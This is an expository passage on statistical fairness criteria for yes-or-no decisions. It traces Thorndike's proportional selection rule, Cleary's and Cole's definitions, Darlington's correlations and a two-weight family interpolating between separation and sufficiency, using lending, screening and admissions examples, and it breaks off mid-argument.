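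Suppose a lender has accurate scores and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. Its north branch has 100 applicants with a 0.6 chance and 100 with a 0.4 chance. Its south branch has the same mix plus 100 applicants with a 0.9 chance.

| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 60 | 150 |
| FP | 40 | 50 |
| FN | 40 | 40 |
| TN | 60 | 60 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.45 |
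| PPV | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| NPV | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both branches approve everyone at 0.6 and refuse everyone at 0.4. The extra applicants in the south are easy cases who raise TPR, FPR and PPV without affecting anyone else.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect in diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ.

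Changing the thresholds can remove such gaps. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would lead to testing 75% of each group. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a test they need, and some white Americans at low risk would get one they are better off without.

The paper also proves that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, the threshold that is best for each individual gives unequal false positive rates and unequal selection rates. The exceptions are rare in the technical sense that a small change to the distributions typically makes the rates unequal.

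A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence about whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard. For the same reason, Hellman's ratio of errors can only be a warning sign. Predictive parity has the same problem, because PPV also differs between the two branches.

Calibration avoids the problem but can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants. If Black and white residents of the same ZIP code default equally often, and Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with more defaults, the bank can score people by ZIP code alone. Its scores are calibrated, but they ignore any information that would show which Black applicants are creditworthy. This example doesn't contradict Hedden, who claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is enough.

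### Policies that are worse for everyone

The lender could not equalize TPR and FPR across the two branches just by moving a threshold. It cannot raise the north branch to the south's rates with the information it has, so it would have to make worse decisions in the south. To bring the south down to a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40, it could refuse 36 of the applicants at 0.9 and 6 of those at 0.6. That would lose 36 good loans and avoid 6 defaults, without benefiting anyone in the north.

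Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where people disagree about goals. For example, the members of a college admissions committee might all want a better-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but differ on how much of one to trade for the other. A policy is strongly dominated if some other policy that fills no more places is better by every member's standards.

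The proof uses the fact that every utility function considered ranks stronger applicants above weaker ones within each group. Any policy that isn't dominated must therefore use a threshold for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one threshold determines the other, and requiring equal TPR determines both. Equal FPR would be a third condition on two thresholds, and it holds only by coincidence. So for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies separation is strongly dominated. The main theorem concerns a version of separation in which the outcome is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and the appendix extends the result to ordinary equalized odds.

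Sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions also imposes two equalities, so it may have the same problem, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Criteria that impose only one equality, such as equal FPR, can sometimes avoid the problem. But one half of sufficiency, equal NPV, leads to a dominated policy in a common case, where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate and the chances of graduating follow beta distributions of similar spread. Equal NPV here corresponds to requiring that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate.

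In one medical example, a care programme has room for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients, and the hospital wants to enrol those who will have high costs. If it enrols the patients with the highest predicted risk, 758 of those enrolled turn out to have high costs and 205 are Black. If it equalizes the false negative rates for Black and white patients, those numbers fall to 747 and 113. Black patients in these data have high costs more often, so their false negative rate starts out lower, and equalizing the rates means raising the risk threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern reverses, and equalizing would enrol more Black patients.

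The results are convincing about consequences, but the standards they use to judge a policy worse give no weight to equal error rates as such. Someone who thinks that applicants are owed equal error rates, much as defendants are owed the same rules of evidence, could accept a smaller or weaker class to achieve them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow that one might favour a fair process on principle, but say that defenders of the formal criteria have often not explained their ethical basis. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical, doubting that the statistical properties of algorithms reveal much about what happens to people.

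### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these arguments take the outcome Y as given. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 offenders, and a tool flags 240 of the offenders and 60 of the other 600 people in each. It satisfies both separation and sufficiency. Now suppose the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and three quarters in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them, and never arrest anyone innocent. An auditor who has only the arrest records would calculate these rates:

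| | True offences, both groups | Arrests, lightly policed group | Arrests, heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.171 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Equal TPR still holds, because the police are no more likely to arrest flagged offenders than unflagged ones, but every other equality fails. The tool even looks harsher on the lightly policed group, whose recorded FPR is higher and recorded PPV lower. An auditor who tried to equalize recorded PPV would make a fair tool unfair by flagging more people in the heavily policed group or fewer in the other.

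The care programme has a similar fault. Among patients with the same predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because poorer access to care had kept their costs down. The score was calibrated for cost but understated how ill Black patients were.

Choosing a better outcome to predict helps in some cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial make-up of those arrests is consistent with victims' reports. Drug arrests in the US, by contrast, fall disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people. For the care programme, they endorse predicting health instead of cost. Where no better outcome is available, neither criterion is fully trustworthy.

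### What each view implies for a compromise

If only separation matters, each step towards equal predictive values makes a rule less fair, and the same is true of each step towards equal error rates if only sufficiency matters. In either case, a rule halfway between the two would be a mistake.

Hedden's position allows some compromise. Calibration applies to scores, and a lender can keep calibrated scores while setting different thresholds for different groups. Hedden mentions such thresholds as one way to deal with unfairness that lies outside the prediction. On this view, a compromise over decisions need not make the scores unfair, but it has to be justified by its effects on people, because fairness does not itself require equal error rates. US law may also be an obstacle. Hellman concludes that different thresholds for different races would count as disparate treatment, though an algorithm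 may use race to determine which other traits predict the outcome.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend that decision-makers list the goals and choose directly among the undominated policies. A compromise that imposes a single equality could produce one of those policies, but a compromise that imposes two usually could not.

The case for a middle ground is strongest for someone who accepts part of each argument. Hellman comes close to this view, treating unequal error rates as a warning sign while conceding that a lack of predictive parity might also be unfair. In the earlier lending example, full sufficiency meant refusing most of the repayers in Group 2, while full separation meant that nearly half of the people approved in that group defaulted. Anyone troubled by both results has a reason to compromise between the two criteria, and the right balance depends on how bad it is to refuse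 a repayer compared with approving a defaulter.

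## Thorndike's rule of proportional selection

Thorndike's rule, the oldest that falls between separation and sufficiency, came out of the American dispute over college and job tests in the 1960s. In *Test Bias* (1966), Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave what became the standard definition of bias. She called a test biased for a group if its predictions for that group's members are consistently too high or too low. The predictions come from a regression line, the straight line that best predicts later performance, such as college grades, from the test score. If the same line fits both groups, the test is unbiased in this sense, however far apart the groups' average scores are.

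Cleary applied the definition to the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three integrated colleges. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that she identified Black students from an admissions office's records, a list from the NAACP and class photographs. The regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did at the third, in the southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, a result few people expected.

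Cleary's criterion is close to sufficiency, because it requires that an applicant's group add nothing to what the score shows about likely performance. A college that follows it admits the people with the highest predicted performance, a policy psychologists came to call the regression model. When one regression line fits both groups, the cut-off is the same for everyone. In 1971 Einhorn and Bass proposed a variant for hiring, the employer's model, which sets the cut-offs so that the lowest-scoring person hired from each group has the same chance of success in the job.

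### Thorndike's objection and Cole's alternative

In the same year, Thorndike argued that a single cut-off score can be fair to every individual and still unfair to the lower-scoring group as a whole, because tests predict performance imperfectly. Suppose one regression line fits both groups and scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. A gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average scores then corresponds to a gap of only half a standard deviation in average performance. The groups overlap more in performance than in scores, so the cut-off excludes more of the lower-scoring group than its performance would justify.

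In practice, groups can differ more in test scores than in job performance. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, an outline of research on hiring tests, Black and white Americans differ by about one standard deviation on tests of general mental ability but by only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in measured job performance.

Thorndike proposed setting the cut-offs so that the groups' selection rates are proportional to the shares of each group that would reach a given level of performance. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In terms of the confusion matrix, (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) must be the same in every group.

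This shifted the question of fairness from the test to its use. Flaugher (1973) concluded in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* that a college can use a biased test fairly and an unbiased one unfairly. Thorndike also wrote that his definition and Cleary's "will always be in conflict".

In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole grouped the existing definitions by whom they served. The regression and employer's models serve the institution, which wants people who will succeed. She thought Thorndike's rule came closer to the applicant's point of view but did not go far enough, because it counts everyone selected, including those who will fail. An applicant who could succeed cares about her own chance of selection, so Cole proposed equal TPR instead, which she called the equal opportunity model.

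### Case B

Cole compared the definitions by applying them to five hypothetical admissions problems. In each, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. In Case B, test scores and later performance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the same regression line fits both groups. The minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower on performance. If all applicants were admitted, 30.85% of the minority group and 50% of the majority group would succeed.

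The table gives the cut-offs and selection rates, with the minority group first. The TPR and PPV columns follow from the same assumptions.

| Rule | Cut-offs | Selected | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and employer's models | 0.71, 0.71 | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.10, 0.37 | 0.74, 0.76 |
| Thorndike's rule | 0.11, 0.78 | 13.3%, 21.6% | 0.27, 0.34 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.02, 0.81 | 16.4%, 20.9% | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.78 |
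| Darlington's model | −0.16, 0.84 | 20%, 20% | 0.38, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.78 |

Richard Darlington's model, in the last row, gives the minority group an explicit bonus, here half a standard deviation of performance. The formulas for the other rules don't mention the minority group, yet the number of minority applicants admitted under them still varies by a factor of more than three.

The choice has little effect on the college's success rate. About 76% of the people admitted would succeed under the regression model, compared with 75% under equal opportunity. Cole found larger drops in two of the other cases, from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%, but in both the test predicted less accurately for the minority group than for the majority.

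In Case B, the regression model gives the two groups different PPVs because of infra-marginality. The last person admitted from each group has a 66% chance of success, but a larger share of the admitted majority applicants are far above the cutoff. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, showed more generally that if a test measures the same thing in two groups that differ in their average but not their spread, the group with the higher average has both the higher TPR and the higher PPV.

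In Case B the gap in PPV is small, about three points, and closing it would make the minority group worse off. The college would have to raise the minority cut-off further and admit only about 3 of the 100 minority applicants. It would admit 13 under Thorndike's rule and 16 under equal TPR, so Thorndike's rule lies between equal PPV and equal TPR, but much nearer to equal TPR.

### Why the rule lies between the two criteria

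TPR and PPV have the same numerator, so dividing the first by the second leaves (TP + FP)/(TP + FN), which is Thorndike's ratio. For any group, therefore:

TPR/PPV = selection rate/base rate

If the right-hand side is the same in two groups, their TPRs differ by the same factor as their PPVs. In Case B, under Thorndike's rule, the minority group's TPR is 0.274 and the majority's is 0.335, a ratio of 0.82. Their PPVs are 0.633 and 0.774, which is also a ratio of 0.82, so neither separation nor sufficiency holds.

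The symmetry is complete when each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The number of people selected, TP + FP, is then the number who would succeed, TP + FN, so FP = FN. It follows that TPR = PPV, and likewise that the true negative rate (TNR) equals NPV. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections approves 500 people in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2, matching the number of repayers in each:

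| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 375 | 190 |
| FP | 125 | 110 |
| FN | 125 | 110 |
| TN | 375 | 590 |
| TPR and PPV | 0.750 | 0.633 |
| TNR and NPV | 0.750 | 0.843 |

These counts are roughly what a single score would produce if it ranked applicants equally well in both groups. The groups differ by 12 points in both TPR and PPV, and by 9 points in both TNR and NPV. If the lender instead gave Group 2 the same error rates as Group 1 in this table, the TPR gap would be zero and the PPV gap would be 19 points. If it gave Group 2 the same predictive values as Group 1, the PPV gap would be zero and the TPR gap would be 50 points.

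When places are scarce, the gaps in TPR and PPV are equal only in relative terms. In Case B, the college has room for 100 people although 231 could succeed, and the gap is 6 percentage points in TPR and 14 in PPV. The equal split also depends on treating false positives and false negatives as equally important, and a lender or a court may have good reason not to do so.

Real selection need not fall between the criteria. In 1989 a committee of the US National Academies examined a federal job aptitude test. The committee's chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives counts for 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed. Supervisors rated the carpenters' performance, and the committee chose arbitrary cut-offs on both the test and the ratings.

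| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed (TP) | 60 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed (FP) | 9 | 5 |
| Good worker, failed (FN) | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, failed (TN) | 11 | 24 |
| TPR | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Passes per good worker | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The committee drew two conclusions from the same data. Black carpenters who passed were more often poor workers than white carpenters who passed, so the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance and was unfair to white carpenters. But half of the good Black workers failed, compared with 15% of the good white workers, so the test was also biased against Black carpenters. Thorndike's rule partly supports the second conclusion, since it would have required 15 or 16 Black carpenters to pass instead of 13. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample had only 45 people and the outcome was supervisors'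 opinions.

The committee decided that the errors of an imperfect test should not fall most heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination, and recommended that some score adjustment continue. The US Employment Service had been ranking applicants within their own ethnic group since 1981. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and a US employer who adjusted scores by race to satisfy Thorndike's rule would probably violate the same ban.

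### What the rule leaves open

Thorndike's rule determines how many people are selected from each group, but not which ones. The lender could approve 300 applicants from Group 2 by drawing lots. About 90 of them would repay, so Group 2's TPR and PPV would both fall from 0.63 to 0.30. But the ratio of selection rate to base rate, which is all the rule depends on, would still be 1.

Selecting people with a poor test is close to selecting them by lottery. Lewis (1979) made this point in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, while looking for a way to judge the training programme for US air traffic controllers. Thorndike's rule does not account for the correlation between the test and later performance, so an employer can satisfy it even when the people selected from two groups have very different chances of success.

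Cole's Case C shows how much success rates can differ between the groups selected under Thorndike's rule. Half of each group could succeed, but the test's correlation with performance is 0.7 in the majority group and only 0.2 in the minority group. Thorndike's rule selects 20% of each group. About 90% of the selected majority applicants would then succeed, compared with 61% of the selected minority applicants. Lewis warned that the selected minority applicants would drop out of training at a higher rate, so the disparity could create a new legal problem at that stage.

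Equal opportunity does not solve this problem. In Case C it selects an even larger share of the minority group, because an institution using a weak test has to select more people to include the same share of those who would succeed. Cole accepted this consequence because she held that finding a better predictor is the institution's job, and that applicants should not bear the burden of its failure to do so. Her argument is reasonable when a selected applicant's failure has minor consequences, but it is less convincing for air traffic control trainees. Cole acknowledged that the institution's claim is stronger when each place requires a large investment.

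Both rules also help whichever group scores lower, whether or not it is the disadvantaged one. Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, reports Petersen and Novick's example of Japanese and Chinese American applicants, who as a higher-scoring minority would face a higher cut-off than white applicants. If the two groups in Case B swap their distributions, a single cut-off admits 46 of the 100 minority applicants, while Thorndike's rule admits 29. Someone who wants proportional selection for its own sake will accept this, but it makes the rule unsuitable for compensating for past discrimination.

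Su stated the general complaint in terms of decision theory. Each rule leads an institution to act as if it had assigned a value to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Under Thorndike's and Cole's rules, these implicit values favour the group with the lower average and the less accurate test, by an amount that depends on the data and that nobody chose.

### Rejecting in proportion to failure

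Petersen and Novick published the best-known objection to Thorndike's rule in 1976. They argued that if it is fair to select people in proportion to the numbers who would succeed, it should be just as fair to reject people in proportion to the numbers who would fail. The two principles usually require different cut-offs, even though they seem equivalent.

Case B shows the contradiction. The college must reject 400 people, and 69.15% of the minority group and 50% of the majority group would fail. To reject applicants in proportion to these failure rates, it would have to turn away 74% of the majority group and 103% of the minority group. So one version of the principle gives the minority group 13 places, while the other cannot be satisfied even if the group gets none.

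Hutchinson and Mitchell report Petersen and Novick's finding that both versions can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or each group's selection rate equals its base rate. In the second case, each group has as many false positives as false negatives (FP = FN).

Petersen and Novick made the same charge against equal opportunity, whose converse is that people who would fail should have the same chance of rejection in every group. The charge is much weaker here, because equal TPR and equal TNR together are separation, which is possible even when base rates differ. Petersen and Novick mistakenly thought it was impossible, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out. The lender in the earlier example met both conditions by giving Group 2 the same error rates as Group 1, and in Case B Cole's cut-offs very nearly meet both, with a false positive rate of about 9% in both groups.

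In one passage, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* mistakenly lists Petersen and Novick's pairing of equal TPR and equal TNR, which they called the conditional probability model and its converse, as equivalent to sufficiency. The pairing is equivalent to separation, as the formula beside it and the paper's table of equivalents correctly show.

*Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) traces the contradiction in Thorndike's rule to its use of ratios. Switching from selection to rejection means subtracting the selection rate and the base rate from one, which changes their ratio but only flips the sign of their difference. The paper therefore proposes that the *difference* between selection rate and base rate be the same in every group, which is base rate tracking applied to decisions. This removes the contradiction but also most of what Thorndike wanted, because in Case B a constant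 difference gives the minority group fewer than 5 places, about as many as the single cut-off does.

### Choosing what counts as success

Every figure in Case B depends on where the college draws the line between success and failure. *A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance in Thorndike's Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, the college can make any disparity in selection satisfy Thorndike's rule by choosing where to draw this line.

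The ratio between the groups' success rates changes with the standard for success. In Case B the minority group's success rate is 62% of the majority's. If the college counted almost any performance as success, nearly everyone in both groups would succeed and the rule would require nearly equal selection rates. If it counted only outstanding performance, the minority group's success rate would fall proportionally much more than the majority's. The college could therefore defend the single cut-off, which admits 4.5% of one group and 23.9% of the other, by defining success as a level that only about 2 in 1,000 majority applicants would reach.

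That definition would be absurd, and a court or a journalist would probably notice. But a college could move the pass mark a little without anyone noticing, and many outcomes, such as grades and supervisors' ratings, have no natural pass mark. The objection also applies to equal TPR and equal PPV, which depend on the same pass mark. It matters most for Thorndike's rule because the two groups' success rates alone determine how that rule divides the places.

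The note proposes that a college able to accept 20% of all applicants should define acceptable performance as the level that 20% of all applicants would reach. In Case B, this lowers the success rate to 10.4% for the minority group and 22.4% for the majority. Because there are now exactly as many places as applicants who would succeed, each group's selection rate equals its base rate, and the minority group gets 10 places instead of 13. FP therefore equals FN in both groups, so rejecting in proportion to failure gives the same result as selecting in proportion to success.

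The drawback is that what counts as success depends on the number of places. A college that doubled its intake would have to lower its standard of acceptable performance to keep its selection fair, even though its applicants and courses had not changed.

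## From Darlington's correlations to the two-weight family

Cleary defined fairness by regression lines and Thorndike defined it by selection rates, which made the two definitions hard to compare. In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote both as statements about correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Darlington also gave group membership a number, such as 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants, so that three correlations describe a test:

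- ρ_AY, between group and outcome, which reflects how far apart the groups are in later performance;
- ρ_RY, between score and outcome, which reflects how well the test predicts;
- ρ_AR, between group and score, which reflects how far apart the groups are in their scores.

A fairness criterion then says what ρ_AR should be, given the other two.

| Criterion | Required ρ_AR | If ρ_AY = 0.2 and ρ_RY = 0.5 |
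|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | ρ_AY | 0.2 |
| No direct effect | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.1 |
| No correlation | 0 | 0 |

Thorndike's version requires the groups to differ in scores as much as they differ in performance. Cleary's version and the "no direct effect" version each require a partial correlation to be zero. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after subtracting the straight-line effect of a third. Cleary's version uses the partial correlation of A and Y, controlling for R. It is proportional to ρ_AY − ρ_AR × ρ_RY, so it is zero when ρ_AR = ρ_AY/ρ_RY. The "no direct effect" version swaps the roles of score and outcome. Group membership must add nothing to a prediction of the score from the outcome, which gives ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY.

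Darlington considered the "no direct effect" version on causal grounds, since ability affects test scores and group membership should affect them only through ability. Hunter and Schmidt objected in 1976 that the recorded outcome is usually a stand-in for ability, such as college grades, and grades earned four years later cannot cause an entrance score. Cole's justification avoids this problem. She noted in a footnote that her equal opportunity model satisfies the same formula, so the formula can be justified by what applicants who would succeed deserve. The model nearly satisfies the formula in her Case B, where the false positive rates also almost match, but equal true positive rates alone do not guarantee this.

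### What one formula shows

Hutchinson and Mitchell noticed that a single parameter λ covers the first three criteria:

ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY^λ

λ = −1 gives Cleary's criterion, λ = 0 gives Thorndike's, and λ = 1 gives "no direct effect". Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the required ρ_AR by ρ_RY, which halves it in the example. Values in between give intermediate requirements, such as 0.14 for λ = 0.5. Thorndike's 0.2 is the geometric mean of Cleary's 0.4 and the 0.1 for "no direct effect", and Darlington described it as a compromise midway between the two. As λ grows without limit, the required ρ_AR approaches 0, which is the fourth criterion.

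The formula also contains an early version of the impossibility theorem. If the test predicts perfectly (ρ_RY = 1) or the groups do not differ in outcome (ρ_AY = 0), every value of λ gives the same answer. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict in every other case. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for risk scores 45 years later.

The worse the test predicts, the further apart the criteria are. The table keeps ρ_AY at 0.2.

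| ρ_RY | Cleary's (λ = −1) | Thorndike's (λ = 0) | No direct effect (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | no solution | 0.20 | 0.02 |

When ρ_RY is 0.2, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 1 between group and score, so the score would just be the group label. When ρ_RY is below 0.2, the required correlation is above 1, so no score can satisfy the criterion. This is because the criterion requires the score to carry all the information that group membership gives about the outcome, and a score that predicts the outcome less well than the group label does cannot do that.

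In practice the limit comes sooner. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, calculate that a normally distributed quantity correlates at 0.798 with a yes-or-no version of itself split at the median, and less if it is split anywhere else. So if the pooled scores of all applicants are normally distributed, ρ_AR cannot exceed 0.798 for two groups, and Cleary's criterion has no solution when ρ_RY is below about 0.25.

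Cleary's criterion makes the errors in predicting the outcome from the score uncorrelated with group. Hutchinson and Mitchell mistakenly report that, of Darlington's four definitions, only "no direct effect" has this property. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the error is Y − ρ_RY × R, and its covariance with group is ρ_AY − ρ_RY × ρ_AR, which is zero under Cleary's criterion. "No direct effect" instead makes the errors in predicting the *score* from the *outcome* uncorrelated with group.

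### From correlations to conditional independence

Just as Cleary's criterion is close to sufficiency, "no direct effect" is close to separation. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, each pair is equivalent only if A, R and Y have a multivariate normal distribution, in which case zero partial correlation is the same as conditional independence. But a group label with two values cannot be normally distributed, so the equivalence is never exact for race or sex.

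Vargha and colleagues give a small example of how the two can come apart. They did not have fairness in mind, but their numbers can describe a selection problem with three grades of outcome:

| Outcome grade | Selected from first group | Selected from second group | Selection rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

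Separation holds exactly, because people with the same outcome have the same chance of selection in both groups. But the partial correlation between group and selection, controlling for the outcome, has a magnitude of 0.13. The selection rate falls and then rises as the grade goes up, so subtracting a linear effect does not remove all of the outcome's influence.

This cannot happen when the outcome has only two values, because a straight line always fits two points. So for yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, separation does imply Darlington's "no direct effect" formula, with the decision D in place of the score, and sufficiency implies Cleary's. The formulas carry over well to the lending example from the earlier sections, where base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 make ρ_AY almost exactly 0.2.

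| How the lender treats Group 2 | Selection rates | Gap | ρ_DY | ρ_AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictive values as Group 1 | 0.550, 0.154 | 0.396 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Selection rate equal to base rate in each group | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Same error rates as Group 1 | 0.550, 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The gaps in selection rates follow the same pattern of dividing, copying and multiplying. Smola and Smola show that under separation the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Under sufficiency it equals the gap in base rates divided by (PPV + NPV − 1), here 0.2/0.505 = 0.396.

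A zero partial correlation between group and decision does not imply separation. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in Group 1, but 66% and 39% in Group 2. Separation fails, but the partial correlation is zero because Group 2's higher approval rate among defaulters offsets its lower rate among repayers. Requiring one correlation to be zero doesn't guarantee that both approval rates are equal across groups, which is a good reason to state a compromise in terms of the confusion matrix.

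### The definition

Hutchinson and Mitchell do this with two weights, λ1 and λ2. A yes-or-no rule satisfies (λ1, λ2)-Thorndikian fairness if both of these ratios are the same in every group:

(a) (TP + λ1·FP) / (TP + λ2·FN)

(b) (TN + λ1·FN) / (TN + λ2·FP)

Condition (b) is condition (a) with positives and negatives swapped, so λ1 multiplies false positives in (a) and false negatives in (b). In both conditions, λ1 weights errors among people who received the same decision, and λ2 weights errors among people with the same outcome.

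Putting in zeros and ones gives four special members.

| (λ1, λ2) | Condition (a) | Condition (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (TP + FP)/TP = 1/PPV | (TN + FN)/TN = 1/NPV | Sufficiency |
| (0, 1) | TP/(TP + FN) = TPR | TN/(TN + FP) = 1 − FPR | Separation |
| (1, 1) | (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) = q/p | (TN + FN)/(TN + FP) = (1 − q)/(1 − p) | Thorndike's rule and its converse |
| (0, 0) | TP/TP = 1 | TN/TN = 1 | No constraint |

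The (0, 0) member imposes no constraint because both ratios equal 1 for any rule that gets at least one positive and one negative right. A rule that makes no errors satisfies every member.

The (1, 1) member is the pairing that Petersen and Novick criticised in 1976, selecting in proportion to success and rejecting in proportion to failure. Their result about it has a short proof. Suppose the ratio in (a) is c in both groups and the ratio in (b) is d in both groups. Then in each group

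q = c·p and 1 − q = d·(1 − p)

Adding the two equations removes q:

1 = c·p + d·(1 − p) = d + (c − d)·p

This must hold for both groups' base rates, p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

0 = (c − d)(p₁ − p₂)

So either the base rates are equal or c = d. If c = d, the preceding equation becomes 1 = d, so both ratios are 1 and q = p in each group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the lender has to approve exactly 500 people in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2. If it has money for only 400 loans, no choice of applicants satisfies both conditions. If the base rates are equal, the conditions still require equal selection rates.

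Hutchinson and Mitchell offer this formula as one way to express a compromise, without recommending it. They also suggest relaxing it by keeping only one of the two conditions.

### Condition (a) alone

With only condition (a), the weights (1, 0) give predictive parity, (0, 1) equal opportunity and (1, 1) Thorndike's original rule. To see what happens in between, divide the top and bottom of (a) by TP:

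(1 + λ1·FP/TP) / (1 + λ2·FN/TP)

Only two quantities matter for each group: the number of false positives per true positive, which depends only on PPV, and the number of false negatives per true positive, which depends only on TPR.

Suppose the score ranks people equally well in both groups, so that they share one ROC curve, and that this curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. As the lender relaxes a group's threshold, false positives per true positive go up and false negatives per true positive go down. Both changes raise the ratio. With Group 1's threshold fixed, the lender needs a threshold for Group 2 that gives the same ratio. If Group 2 has the same TPR as Group 1, it has more false positives per true positive, because defaulters are more common there, so its ratio is too high. If it has the same PPV as Group 1, its TPR is lower, so it has more false negatives per true positive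 and its ratio is too low. The matching threshold must therefore lie between these two. This argument works for any nonnegative weights that are not both zero, so condition (a) interpolates between predictive parity and equal opportunity when the groups share such a ROC curve.

Suppose, for example, that both groups have the ROC curve TPR = FPR^(1/4). The area under it is 0.8, so the score ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter 80% of the time. Base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3. The lender approves 70% of the repayers in Group 1 and therefore 0.7⁴ = 24% of the defaulters. In total, it approves 47.0% of the group, with a PPV of 0.745.

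Under predictive parity, the two groups must have the same ratio of false positives to true positives. In Group 1 this ratio is 0.7⁴/0.7 = 0.343. In Group 2 it is (0.7/0.3) × TPR³, where 0.7/0.3 is the number of defaulters per repayer. Setting the two equal gives TPR³ = 0.147, so TPR = 0.528. For the other weights, the equation has to be solved numerically.

| (λ1, λ2) | TPR in Group 2 | PPV in Group 2 | Selection rate in Group 2 | Repayers approved per 1,000 people | Defaulters approved per 1,000 people |
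|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.528 | 0.745 | 21.3% | 158 | 54 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.593 | 0.673 | 26.4% | 178 | 86 |
| (1, 1) | 0.612 | 0.651 | 28.2% | 184 | 98 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.633 | 0.628 | 30.2% | 190 | 112 |
| (0, 1) | 0.700 | 0.555 | 37.8% | 210 | 168 |

Thorndike's rule is about midway between predictive parity and equal opportunity in TPR. Moving from predictive parity to Thorndike's rule adds 25 repayers and 44 defaulters. Moving from there to equal opportunity adds another 26 repayers but 70 defaulters, because lowering the threshold further adds people with lower scores.

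Raising λ2 from 0 to 0.5 covers about three quarters of the distance to Thorndike's rule, so a lender who picks a weight of 0.5 will end up well past halfway.

When the two weights are equal, their size hardly changes the TPR. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give a TPR of 0.613, nearly the same as (1, 1), and very small equal weights give 0.615. If both weights are very large, the correct decisions become negligible in the ratio, and condition (a) reduces to treatment equality, meaning the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, which here gives a TPR of 0.606.

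### The weights are not costs

In condition (b) of the definition, λ1 multiplies false negatives, so λ1 and λ2 cannot be read as the penalties for a false positive and a false negative, respectively.

The reading also fails for condition (a) alone. If λ1 were the cost of a false positive, raising it should lead the lender to make fewer false positives. This happens in the table because Group 1 sets the standard and Group 2 must match it. But suppose Group 2 sets the standard, with a TPR of 0.7, and the lender adjusts Group 1.

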